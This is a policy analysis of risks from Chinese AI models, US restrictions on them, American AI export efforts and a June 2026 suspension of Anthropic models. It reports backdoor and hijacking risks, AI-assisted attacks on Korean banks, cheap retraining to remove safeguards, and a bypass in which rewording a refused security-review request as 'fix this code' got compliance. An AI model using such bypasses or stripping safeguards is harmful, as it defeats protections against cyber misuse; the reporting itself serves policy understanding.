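Beijing would have reasons to want a backdoor and the legal power to ask for one. Remler adds that since 2021 Chinese companies have had to report security flaws to the government before making them public, which could let its intelligence services learn about a model's weak points early. He sees a precedent in the backdoors that American and allied regulators say they found in Huawei's equipment. As Sharma noted, though, nobody has publicly confirmed that China used one for espionage.

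Beijing also has reasons not to plant a backdoor in open weights. Published weights can't be recalled, so researchers could find the backdoor years later, and the discovery could ruin the developer's foreign business. Once a customer is running its own copy, the developer can't see whether the trigger has worked or change it if it hasn't. Sabotage is easier through an API, where the developer can target one customer and then remove the evidence. Customers who host the model themselves avoid that risk, but they are still exposed to any backdoor in the weights.

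### Losing updates or access

A Chinese supplier could also cut off access to its models. CNAS (2026) cites a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in July to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as banning public release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have predicted a clampdown since January 2025, but that open releases have continued.

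If a foreign developer cut off access to its model, a company that uses the API could lose service the same day. A company with its own copy would keep the model but get no more fixes from the developer. If researchers then found a new way to hijack the model, the company would have to retrain it, add filters or replace it.

### When the victim doesn't use the model

Two pieces of evidence often cited in arguments about the safety of Chinese models have little bearing on the danger to companies that use them.

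The first is the September 2026 advisory in which the NSA, CISA and the FBI accuse six Chinese developers of distilling American models. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. If the agencies are right, the victims are American AI companies. Copying Claude's answers might be a good reason to punish Moonshot, but it doesn't make Moonshot's model, Kimi, more dangerous to a company that runs it.

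The second is a series of attacks on South Korean financial companies in late September and early October. Seven of the companies reported leaks affecting more than 68,000 people, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*. About 25,000 of those people were Shinhan Bank customers, whose exposed details included names, phone numbers and incomes. The attackers avoided the banks' core systems. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) says they kept probing weaker systems used by employees, contractors and loan agents, and probably tried passwords stolen in earlier breaches.

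Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-language tool that uses AI models to look for weaknesses and plan attacks. Its makers designed it for security testing and published it for anyone to use. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, told The Korea Times that people would have needed weeks or months to plan attacks on this scale (*How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, 2026).

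The attacker left records of some AI sessions exposed online. According to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*, ARTEX mainly used a DeepSeek model, probably through a reseller. The attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6, both through Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Researchers have moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money. According to The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*, the Seoul security firm Logpresso found a possible link to a Chinese group that carries out attacks for hire, but said this didn't prove who was responsible.

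The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee call these breaches "an early warning" in a report mostly about American companies that build on Chinese models. The breaches are a good warning about what attackers can do with cheap AI, but the banks' own choice of models made no difference to the attack. A bank that ran Qwen on its own servers would have been no easier to break into for that reason than one that had never used a Chinese model.

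ARTEX can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the problem isn't limited to Chinese models. Remler describes an earlier case in which an attacker, probably Chinese, used Anthropic's system to run an almost fully automated hacking campaign. Anthropic could detect that campaign, but no developer can watch or switch off a model that an attacker has downloaded.

### How much comes from Chinese origin

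Chinese law and politics make some of these risks worse, while others come with almost any AI model.

| Risk | What Chinese origin adds | What other models share |
|---|---|---|
| Data exposure | Companies must help Chinese intelligence agencies | Any API provider can see its customers' requests |
| Political slant | The state requires it of every developer | Any developer can build in its owner's opinions |
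| Insecure code | Political training may make some models' code worse | All models write some flawed code |
| Hijacking | Probably nothing, since results differ so much between Chinese models | Any agent that reads outside material is exposed |
| Deliberate backdoor | A government that might want one and could demand it | Nobody can fully rule one out in any large model |
| Loss of updates | Beijing could restrict all Chinese developers at once | Any developer can stop releasing models |
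| Misuse by attackers | Many Chinese developers have neglected safeguards | Users can remove the safeguards from any open-weight model |

Some developers' neglect of safeguards is well documented. Remler reports that Tencent's models refused 98% of harmful biology questions but later releases refused 6%, and that ByteDance's refusal rate fell from 96% to 7%. Both rates recovered after public tests exposed the drop. Chinese companies could fix this without a change in Chinese law, and some newer models, including Kimi K2 Thinking, refuse most such questions.

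*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models in general, points out that even good safeguards are of limited use once a model's weights are public, because users can retrain the model to get around them. The House committees say retraining GLM-5.3 this way would cost a few thousand dollars. American open-weight models have the same weakness.

Researchers mostly compare Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, which makes it hard to separate the effect of Chinese origin from the effect of open weights. A fairer test would compare Chinese and American open-weight models of similar size and price, with the same filters. CrowdStrike came closest by including two Western open-weight models, and CAISI had gpt-oss among its American models in 2025. A company that replaces Qwen with an American open-weight model can expect to escape Beijing's censorship rules, but until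 there are more such tests, it has no good reason to assume the new model will write safer code or be harder to hijack.

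## Which restrictions on Chinese models answer which risks

Outside government work, American companies are mostly free to use Chinese models. The main federal restrictions in force name only one developer, DeepSeek. Members of Congress and some officials want to go much further. But a rule that protects an agency's data may do nothing to stop a hacker, and bans on use are least effective against the dangers of open weights.

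### The DeepSeek orders

On July 24, 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove existing ones, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). The department did not publish the order until October 20. Mullin used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the heads of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and national intelligence exclude a supplier from federal contracts on the recommendation of a council of agencies, according to National Law Review's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. Officials had barely used the law before. The first order under it, against the software company Acronis, came only in September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain* (2025).

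The purchasing ban covers DeepSeek and its affiliates. The removal order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", so an agency might have to delete an American chatbot built on DeepSeek's weights. Mullin exempted national security systems and those holding the most closely guarded intelligence. Agencies also had 60 days, until September 22, to request an exception, for instance if removal would disrupt a critical mission. The order became public almost a month after that deadline.

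The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence have issued their own DeepSeek orders without giving reasons. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the civilian order as broader because it covers products that other companies developed with DeepSeek. Civilian contractors must make a reasonable effort to find out whether they or their subcontractors used DeepSeek on a government contract. They must report any use they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

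The order probably changed little for most federal employees. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek on January 28, 2025, and the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department, Texas and Virginia barred it from government devices (NDTV Profit, *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*). New York and Tennessee also restricted its use by government staff. Congress added limits for intelligence systems in December 2025 (BOL News, *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*). Demand was also low. By June 2025, the Department of Agriculture had recorded only one attempt to reach DeepSeek since January (FedScoop, *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened*). The order changes more for contractors, who now have to check the products they use for DeepSeek.

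Mullin's reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's own apps and API, which collect personal details and send users' prompts to servers in China. An agency that runs the weights on its own computers avoids these risks. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that some of his privacy concerns could apply to American models too. Mullin also warned that the models might contain malware, but the research he cited was about flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. One concern in the signed order, that the models could produce inaccurate or biased content, does apply to the weights (MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*).

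Tests of the weights give some grounds for keeping them out of government, but those grounds aren't specific to DeepSeek. In Booz Allen's tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder got far worse than DeepSeek's model when the prompt said the code was for a US agency. Under the civilian order alone, an agency could replace DeepSeek with Qwen.

### What the House committees want to add

Garbarino and Moolenaar made 12 recommendations in their November report. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they want to extend the ban on DeepSeek in federal systems to all Chinese-developed models, remove those models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and bar the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. Mint reports that the ban would also cover work on federal contracts. A programmer who used a coding tool built on Kimi to write software for an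 agency could break the rules even if the agency never ran Kimi.

The chairmen also want systematic testing of Chinese models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and an "AI bill of materials" listing what a product contains, according to Smalley. They have not asked for a general ban on private use. In July, they wrote to DoorDash that Chinese models had practical benefits, and called for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications" (House Homeland Security Committee).

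Moolenaar had already tried to cover all Chinese developers at once. In June 2025 he and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Select Committee's senior Democrat, introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. It would bar executive agencies from using models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the council behind the DeepSeek order would keep a list of those models, according to ThePrint. The bill includes exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek. Restricting models by country makes more sense than naming developers one at a time if the concern is Chinese law. Mullin signed the DeepSeek order 18 months after the release of DeepSeek-R1 and eight days after Moonshot announced the far more capable Kimi K3.

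| Measure | Status | Danger it mainly reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek orders | In force | Data exposure in government | Other Chinese developers and most private use |
| Ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contracts | Proposed | Data exposure and hidden behaviour in government work | Most private use |
| Removal from sensitive infrastructure functions | Proposed | Hidden behaviour where a failure would do the most harm | Attacks from outside |
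| AI bill of materials | Proposed | Hidden behaviour, by showing which products contain a faulty model | Faults that nobody has found |
| American open-weight programme | Proposed | Commercial lock-in | Misuse, since attackers could download these models too |
| Threat sharing and stronger defences | Proposed | Misuse by attackers | Attackers' access to the models |

Data exposure is the easiest of these dangers to reduce. A rule against sending sensitive data to servers run by Chinese companies would be enough, without a ban on Chinese models, and agencies could still run the models on servers they control. Some private companies already face a version of this rule. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* warns that a company with technology subject to export controls can break the law by how it uses a Chinese model. Pasting a controlled design into a chatbot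 hosted in China is presumably the simplest way to do so.

A ban on use does almost nothing to stop attackers, because people like whoever broke into the South Korean banks would ignore it. Washington could order Hugging Face, an American company, to take down GLM-5.3, but people around the world already have copies, and Zhipu could host the weights in China. A takedown would mainly inconvenience people who obey the law, including defenders who use the model to investigate attacks. Faster patching would do more good, whichever country's model an attacker uses.

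### Tracing a renamed model

Any ban on Chinese models depends on recognising them, even when they have been renamed and built into other products. National Law Review reports that roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face are based on Alibaba's Qwen. Many of them presumably have names that don't indicate a connection to Alibaba.

An inspector has three main ways to identify a model, and each fails in common situations:

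- A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. It identifies an exact copy, but further training changes the weights and therefore the hash.
- Comparing the weights directly can reveal that one model descends from another, since light retraining leaves most of the numbers close to their original values. The inspector needs both sets of weights, though, and a company with a closed product may not hand them over.
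- A model's habits, such as odd phrasings, can point to its origin. But a model can pick up habits from another model's answers without containing any of its weights.

A bill-of-materials rule would instead require suppliers to declare what is in their products. In June 2026, a member of Congress filed a proposed amendment with the House Rules Committee that would require suppliers to give the Pentagon, within 48 hours of a request, a machine-readable list of the software, data and hardware behind an AI system. The list would need enough detail for officials to judge how a newly discovered flaw affected the system. Such a list would be useful for American models too, and a company could keep one even if Congress banned nothing.

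The list's accuracy depends on suppliers' knowledge and honesty. Suppose, for illustration, that each company in a supply chain has a 90% chance of correctly recording where its model came from. The chance that the record is still right is 0.9³, or about 73%, after three companies and 59% after five. The list would also be least likely to identify models whose origin someone is deliberately hiding. Officials could check some claims by comparing model weights, which would make lying riskier.

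Even with perfect records, Congress would have to decide what counts as Chinese. DeepSeek's retrained version of Llama, for example, has an American base and Chinese training. The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" might cover only products that contain a DeepSeek model, or also ordinary software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises similar questions about a wider ban, including whether it would cover a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

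### Legal routes to a wider ban

The analyst Paul Triolo identifies five legal bases for an executive order against Chinese models (MacCarthy, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, 2026). President Trump could restrict what agencies buy and use, pressure companies through their federal contracts, ban the models only in critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses, apply rules on technology supply chains, or declare a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Only the supply-chain rules and emergency powers look broad enough to reach something like Airbnb's customer service assistant. Congress could also act directly, as Senator Josh Hawley proposed in early 2025 with a bill to ban the import or use of Chinese AI altogether (ExecutiveBiz, *Understanding DeepSeek & What It Means for GovCons*, 2025).

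A broad ban might not survive in court. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. It is unclear whether the First Amendment protects model weights as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. Purchasing rules avoid much of this trouble because the government is choosing its own software, not telling others what to publish or download.

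Officials have considered softer methods too. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* relays an Axios report that they discussed putting Chinese labs on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American companies that host Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability. The Commerce Department had drafted rules by summer 2025, but advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked them. Kimi K3's release and White House staff changes then strengthened the supporters of restrictions. However, Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* reported in June 2026 that Washington was holding off on the blacklisting to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

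Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that officials would create just enough legal uncertainty for banks and other regulated companies to avoid Chinese models. He warned against scaring the big cloud companies into dropping the models, because startups would then turn to "sketchier providers". OpenAI would gain customers from such a policy, but his warning is sound. A startup that can no longer rent Kimi from an American cloud might send its data directly to Moonshot, Kimi's Chinese developer, so a clumsy restriction on hosting could increase the data exposure it was meant to prevent.

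Testing would be an alternative to both a ban and vague warnings. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls for mandatory safety testing of all models, whatever their origin. MacCarthy has also suggested that cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face should have to check that foreign open models have passed American safety tests before hosting them. Testing fits the evidence better than a ban by nationality, because Chinese models vary widely in how easily attackers can hijack them. It would still miss a well-hidden backdoor, and users could download an uncertified model from a site abroad.

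### What critics say a ban would cost

Startups could lose the most from restrictions on Chinese models. The Atlantic Council cites a survey by Y Combinator, a startup investor, in which nearly half the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The survey covered only Y Combinator's own network and included open-weight models from any country, so it doesn't show what share of American startups rely on Chinese ones. It does suggest that many small companies would have to rebuild part of their products, and those that moved to closed American models could face much larger bills.

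Critics also suspect that the restrictions are protectionist. MacCarthy compares a possible ban to the tariffs that keep cheap Chinese electric cars out of the United States, and The Decoder points out that restrictions would protect the market position of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable, but a rule that protects a company's profits can also protect an agency's data. It is better to judge a rule by whether it goes further than the danger requires. Keeping Chinese models out of a power station's control systems is fairly easy to justify, but stopping DoorDash from running one on American servers to review simple code would be much harder.

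Uren calls the House report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks because it warns of problems that ordinary security tests might miss, which is true of any AI system. That is a fair criticism of the public report. But even without a confirmed backdoor, a government can reasonably keep Chinese models out of its most sensitive systems, because its main rival can command the suppliers. In those systems, the higher price of an American model is small compared with the damage a failure could do.

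### China's limits on American models, and on its own

Beijing objected to the DeepSeek order the day it appeared in the Federal Register. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed "overstretching of the concept of national security" and would protect its companies' rights (Chan Ho-Him, 2026, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban*).

China's own rules are stricter than America's, which still let ordinary companies use Chinese models. According to MacCarthy's July article, China has not approved any American model for use in the country. American AI companies don't officially serve Chinese users either. Chinese researchers have used American models through foreign proxies, and the authorities mostly tolerated this. But they recently told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, claiming that security flaws let the United States monitor what users did. Much of Mullin's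 case against DeepSeek rests on the same concern, that a rival government could get at whatever users type. If that is a good reason to keep DeepSeek's app out of an American government office, it is also a good reason to keep Claude out of a Chinese one.

Beijing is also moving to limit foreign access to China's best models. MacCarthy wrote in July that it was beginning to require that the most capable ones be closed and available only to approved users. In mid-October, days before the DeepSeek order became public, it proposed restrictions on exporting certain advanced AI models. If these rules take effect and cover published weights, they could stop criminals from downloading the next model like GLM-5.3, which no American ban on use can do. They would also cut American companies off from new Chinese models without any action by Congress.

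## Why exporting American AI to allies counts as leading

If Beijing restricts exports of its best models, foreign buyers will have another reason to choose American ones. The Trump administration already treats winning those buyers as part of leading in AI. William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that continued leadership "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies around the world". According to Kahl and Mitre's *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, David Sacks said while he was Trump's AI adviser that America would be winning if 80% of the world used its technology and losing if 80% used China's.

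### How a sale could bring security

The US government wants to export the whole AI stack, which includes chips, data centres, models and applications. If an allied government buys all of these from American companies to run its tax office and hospitals, the companies earn money that they can spend on better chips and models. The ally's engineers learn American tools and write software to fit them, so its next purchase will probably be American too. Chinese suppliers don't handle its sensitive data. The US government also gains influence over the ally, which now needs American updates, replacement chips and export licences.

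| Expected result | Kind of benefit | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue for American companies | Commercial, with a security benefit if it pays for better models | While chips are scarce, a foreign sale may only replace a domestic one |
| Wider use of American standards | Mostly commercial | Buyers can run Chinese models on American chips |
| No Chinese suppliers in sensitive systems | Security, for the ally and for Americans who share secrets with it | The ally could get the same protection without buying American |
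| Influence over the ally | Security, for Washington | The ally may see it as a threat and look for another supplier |

Export revenue probably matters less now than officials suggest, because American data centres are short of chips and would have bought many of those that go to allies.

Sacks doesn't specify which layer of the stack counts toward his 80%. A Brazilian data centre that runs Alibaba's Qwen on Nvidia chips uses American hardware and a Chinese model, so the United States and China could both claim it.

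Keeping Chinese suppliers out is the clearest security benefit. A ministry that stops sending documents to a server in China is safer from Chinese intelligence. But a French or Korean system would protect the documents from Beijing just as well, so this is more a reason to avoid Chinese services than to choose American ones.

Influence over an ally benefits Washington, but the ally may see it as a drawback. It works only if the ally fears losing something it needs, and a government that fears this enough will look for alternatives. If Washington uses its influence often, it will therefore lose some of it.

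### The exports programme

President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025. Companies apply as consortia, and each consortium must offer the full stack, including data preparation and cybersecurity. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), an American company must lead the consortium, no Chinese company may join, the package must leave out Chinese technology at every key layer, and the company that owns the model must be at least 51% American.

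Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes the rollout as late and at times confusing. Companies were still keen to take part, and the Commerce Department received 78 applications by the June deadline, three times its internal estimate, according to IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026).

On November 16 the department picked the first 33 packages. Nineteen companies lead them, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. By then the department had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". Some of the packages are more modest than that name suggests. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) describes one as Salesforce's cloud service,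 its data-management software and its AI agents for businesses.

American commercial diplomats now offer the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The chosen groups also get introductions to foreign governments, faster export licence reviews and priority for federal financing. The faster reviews are more valuable because the ordinary process is slow. Mondaq mentions reports of a licensing backlog and an exodus of staff at the Commerce Department. Officials told IANS that they had too few people for their expanding commercial diplomacy work.

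At a summit in India in February 2026, the White House added more inducements, which the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) summarises. A "national champions" scheme would combine the products of partner countries' leading AI companies with the American stack. New financing would come through the World Bank, the US Export-Import Bank and an American development lender. A Tech Corps within the Peace Corps, the US government's overseas volunteer agency, would help importing countries use AI in public services.

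It is hard to tell how many sales the AI Exports Program will cause. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The think tank CNAS (2025) sensibly proposed spending public money only on exports that matter for national security and that the market would not have delivered.

The program's rules partly favour exports to countries that might otherwise buy Chinese technology. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that applicants must name a target market and the foreign competition there. Their case is generally stronger if American help could sway a buyer who is choosing between American and Chinese technology. But this isn't a requirement, so a package for a rich country that was never going to buy Chinese technology could presumably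 still qualify.

### What governments had signed by late 2026

By early December 2026, the programme had done more to support sales efforts than to generate sales. A consortium on the list gets access to government help, but the listing doesn't come with a contract. The department planned to open a second route on November 30 for groups formed around a single deal. These groups would have to supply only the layers the buyer wanted.

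The firmest recent agreement is with Qatar. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), dated November 23, the department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. Nobody has to buy that many. By May the same department had approved nearly three times as many chips, though probably older ones, for buyers in China.

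Qatar wanted the chips and had plenty of money to buy them but lacked American permission, so the deal doesn't show that export promotion can win over a doubtful customer. The deal's main security value is in the rules Qatar accepted on who can enter the data centres, who can use the chips remotely and how operators must check their customers' identities. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, will monitor compliance.

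Agreements with other partners are broader and less concrete. The AI Opportunity Partnership with India covers "pro-innovation regulation" and digital infrastructure, according to the Atlantic Council. A framework agreement with Japan deals partly with critical materials for AI. Neither is an order for American systems. An article in Just Security argues that India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because Washington has moved away from predictable, rules-based export controls.

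American officials had also signed more than 28 agreements on critical minerals by July. These agreements help the United States obtain supplies rather than export AI, but both efforts are meant to reduce China's influence.

In the week it chose the 33 packages, the Commerce Department also made some exports harder. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule from its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a Singaporean company to get a licence for the advanced chips in its own data centre, but lets Amazon build one in Singapore without a licence if it meets reporting requirements. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tougher licensing.

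Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the rule covers the United Arab Emirates, except for deals that involve only preapproved companies, and disrupts Israeli designers of advanced chips who don't already have approval. BIS has good reason to worry about smuggling, particularly through Southeast Asia. But a government deciding whether to rely on American AI will notice that the Commerce Department, which promotes it, can also change the terms suddenly.

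### What China offers

China's open-weight models are free, and Beijing can't take back a downloaded copy, but a country still needs computers to run it. According to the Atlantic Council, China supplies those too through its Digital Silk Road, a programme that bundles AI with digital infrastructure for developing countries. The infrastructure creates much more dependence than the free models do. A government with its data on Chinese-hosted systems has to go back to Chinese companies for repairs and expansion, and Beijing could pressure it much as Washington could pressure a buyer of the American stack.

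China's diplomats have presented their country as the champion of poorer countries' access to AI. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) lists China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, its 2024 plan to help other countries build AI capacity, and its 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan. At a United Nations meeting in May 2026, China's vice minister of science and technology promoted the country's role in shaping UN rules for AI. Washington has been wary of such forums, and in November Trump again rejected restrictive global rules.

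Wong and Fedasiuk think this diplomacy will cost American companies money. Chinese rules cover what data a developer may train on, what a model may say and which reviews it must pass before release. One Chinese government think tank tests models on "sensitive politics", including territorial disputes. If another country copied such rules, Chinese developers would already comply, while American ones would have to build a compliant version or stay out of that market. But supporting a Chinese initiative at the UN doesn't commit a government to copying China's rules. Wong and Fedasiuk accept that China's efforts may so far have been more performance than substance, but expect Beijing to gain goodwill anyway.

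There is much less evidence about what lower-income countries use. Kahl and Mitre argue that American companies follow the market to wealthy partners and leave much of Africa, Asia and Latin America to Chinese suppliers, who offer subsidised infrastructure and "good enough" AI. The Qatar deal fits that pattern, since Qatar is one of the richest countries. But Kahl and Mitre don't measure how far Chinese companies have filled the gap.

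The usual statistics on Chinese models don't help much. Lawfare reports that Chinese open-weight models account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026, but developers who use that service may have little in common with a health ministry in Zambia. Hugging Face download counts don't show where a model is used. In some poor countries, unreliable electricity and weak digital infrastructure probably limit every supplier, so whoever pays for power and data centres may have more influence than whoever makes the better model.

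### Customers or partners

The exports programme mostly treats allies as customers. Foreign companies may join a consortium, but they can't lead one. Because the French developer Mistral isn't majority American-owned, it couldn't supply a closed model for any of the 33 packages, although an American company could adapt one of Mistral's open-weight models. The national champions scheme would give foreign companies a larger role, but still within an American system.

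The Atlantic Council's commission on AI, which reported in June 2026, thinks this is the wrong way to treat allies, particularly European ones. It argues that a system made entirely of American technology makes allies fear a "kill switch" that Washington could use to force a diplomatic concession. Washington's suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's newest models that month added to that fear. The commission instead wants "allied AI stacks", in which partner countries supply some of the layers and help write the safety and security standards. It also wants Washington to agree on contingency plans with allies to keep their services running during a crisis.

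The commissioners included staff of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Anthropic, and at least three of their companies (Microsoft, Salesforce and Snowflake) now have packages on the Commerce Department's list. All the commissioners' companies would benefit if allied governments trusted American suppliers more. The commission worries about governments that require data to stay within their borders or favour local companies, though it says such favouritism was "more a risk than a reality" in early 2026. Its advice may still be good for allies, since a supplier trying to win their trust has to offer something in return.

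The commission is less convincing on how to make American promises binding. A contingency plan helps if a cable fails or a war breaks out, but it helps much less in a dispute with Washington, which would then have a reason to break its promise. An ally would be safer with a working copy of the model on its own computers, but American companies have strong commercial and security reasons not to hand over the weights of their best models.

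Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, goes much further and proposes that the United States, its allies and AI companies eventually train frontier models together in a few very secure facilities. They would start with a pilot project, increase investment if it worked, bring in the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Countries would join partly to get advanced chips, which Belfield would deny to any state without certified safety regulation. Under the Qatar deal, by contrast, the buyer gets chips by promising to guard them but gets no say in how anyone trains the models.

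A joint project could give allies a real say, because they would share ownership of the model. It could also make racing between companies less likely. Belfield expects it to be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project controlled by one company or one state.

His case, however, assumes that training runs will keep growing, perhaps to 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, and become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states. He concedes that the proposal would be much less compelling if better algorithms broke that trend. So far American companies have been able to afford the training, and Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with under 10²⁶ operations. A company that can build a frontier model by itself has little reason to share control with a dozen governments, so the US government would have to force the leading labs to join or pay them a great deal.

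If the shared data centres were all in the United States, an American president could still lock the partners out, whatever share of the project they owned. Spreading the data centres across several countries would reduce that danger but make it harder to protect the model from spies.

### What allies already supply

The American AI stack already relies partly on allies. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of Nvidia's best chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory used with them. The Atlantic Council's commission counts chip manufacturing and high-bandwidth memory among America's weak spots.

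These supplies are unusually hard to replace. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods that governments control to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has six to 59 manufacturers. Building another TSMC would take years even with unlimited money.

This makes one of the export programme's rules rather awkward. Hardware automatically passes the test for American content if at least 51% of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States, and a server full of Taiwanese-made processors and Korean memory could easily fall short. Companies below the threshold can presumably argue their case in other ways, but it would be simpler to acknowledge that the best "American" hardware is a joint product.

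The State Department comes closer to admitting this. Its Pax Silica initiative seeks partners for every stage of the supply chain, from refining minerals to making chips and models. In August the department also launched a programme to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). The commission asks whether a country's contribution to the supply chain could replace some of its traditional military commitments. South Korea could then argue that its memory-chip factories strengthen the alliance as much as extra defence spending would.

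The United States and its allies therefore depend on each other, but allies would find it much harder to use that dependence as leverage. Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military support, and their chip companies sell to American customers they can't easily replace. ASML makes important parts of its machines in California. The Dutch government could block new shipments, but chipmakers would go on using the machines they already have, so the damage would build up over months or years. A cut in supplies of Korean memory chips would hurt sooner, once American stocks ran out. If Washington ordered an American company to stop serving an allied country, users there could lose access to the company's closed models the same day.

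## What the June 2026 cut-off showed allies

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours nobody could use them, even in the United States. The department lifted the order 18 days later. Several European politicians concluded that Europe needed its own AI, but the EU and Britain spent much of the summer trying to get more access to American models.

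### Eighteen days in June

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to let the government test their best models before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic had already been testing Fable 5 with the American and British governments, and launched it on June 9. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards against hacking.

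Researchers at Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, then found a way around those safeguards. According to CEPA (2026), a Washington think tank, the researchers asked Fable 5 for a security review of code containing known and planted flaws, and it refused. When they asked it to "fix this code", it complied.

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including the company's own employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and no quick way to check its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

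In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays a fuller account from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable, and that officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

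Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the examples it had seen exposed a few minor, already known flaws that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without a bypass. It also said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases.

The later evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the technical point. In its tests, weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, could reproduce Amazon's results. Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert who read the research at Anthropic's request, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. But the officials had some reason to worry. If rewording a request can get past a safeguard, other people may find more damaging ways past it. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to play down the problem, since it had just launched the product and was preparing to sell shares.

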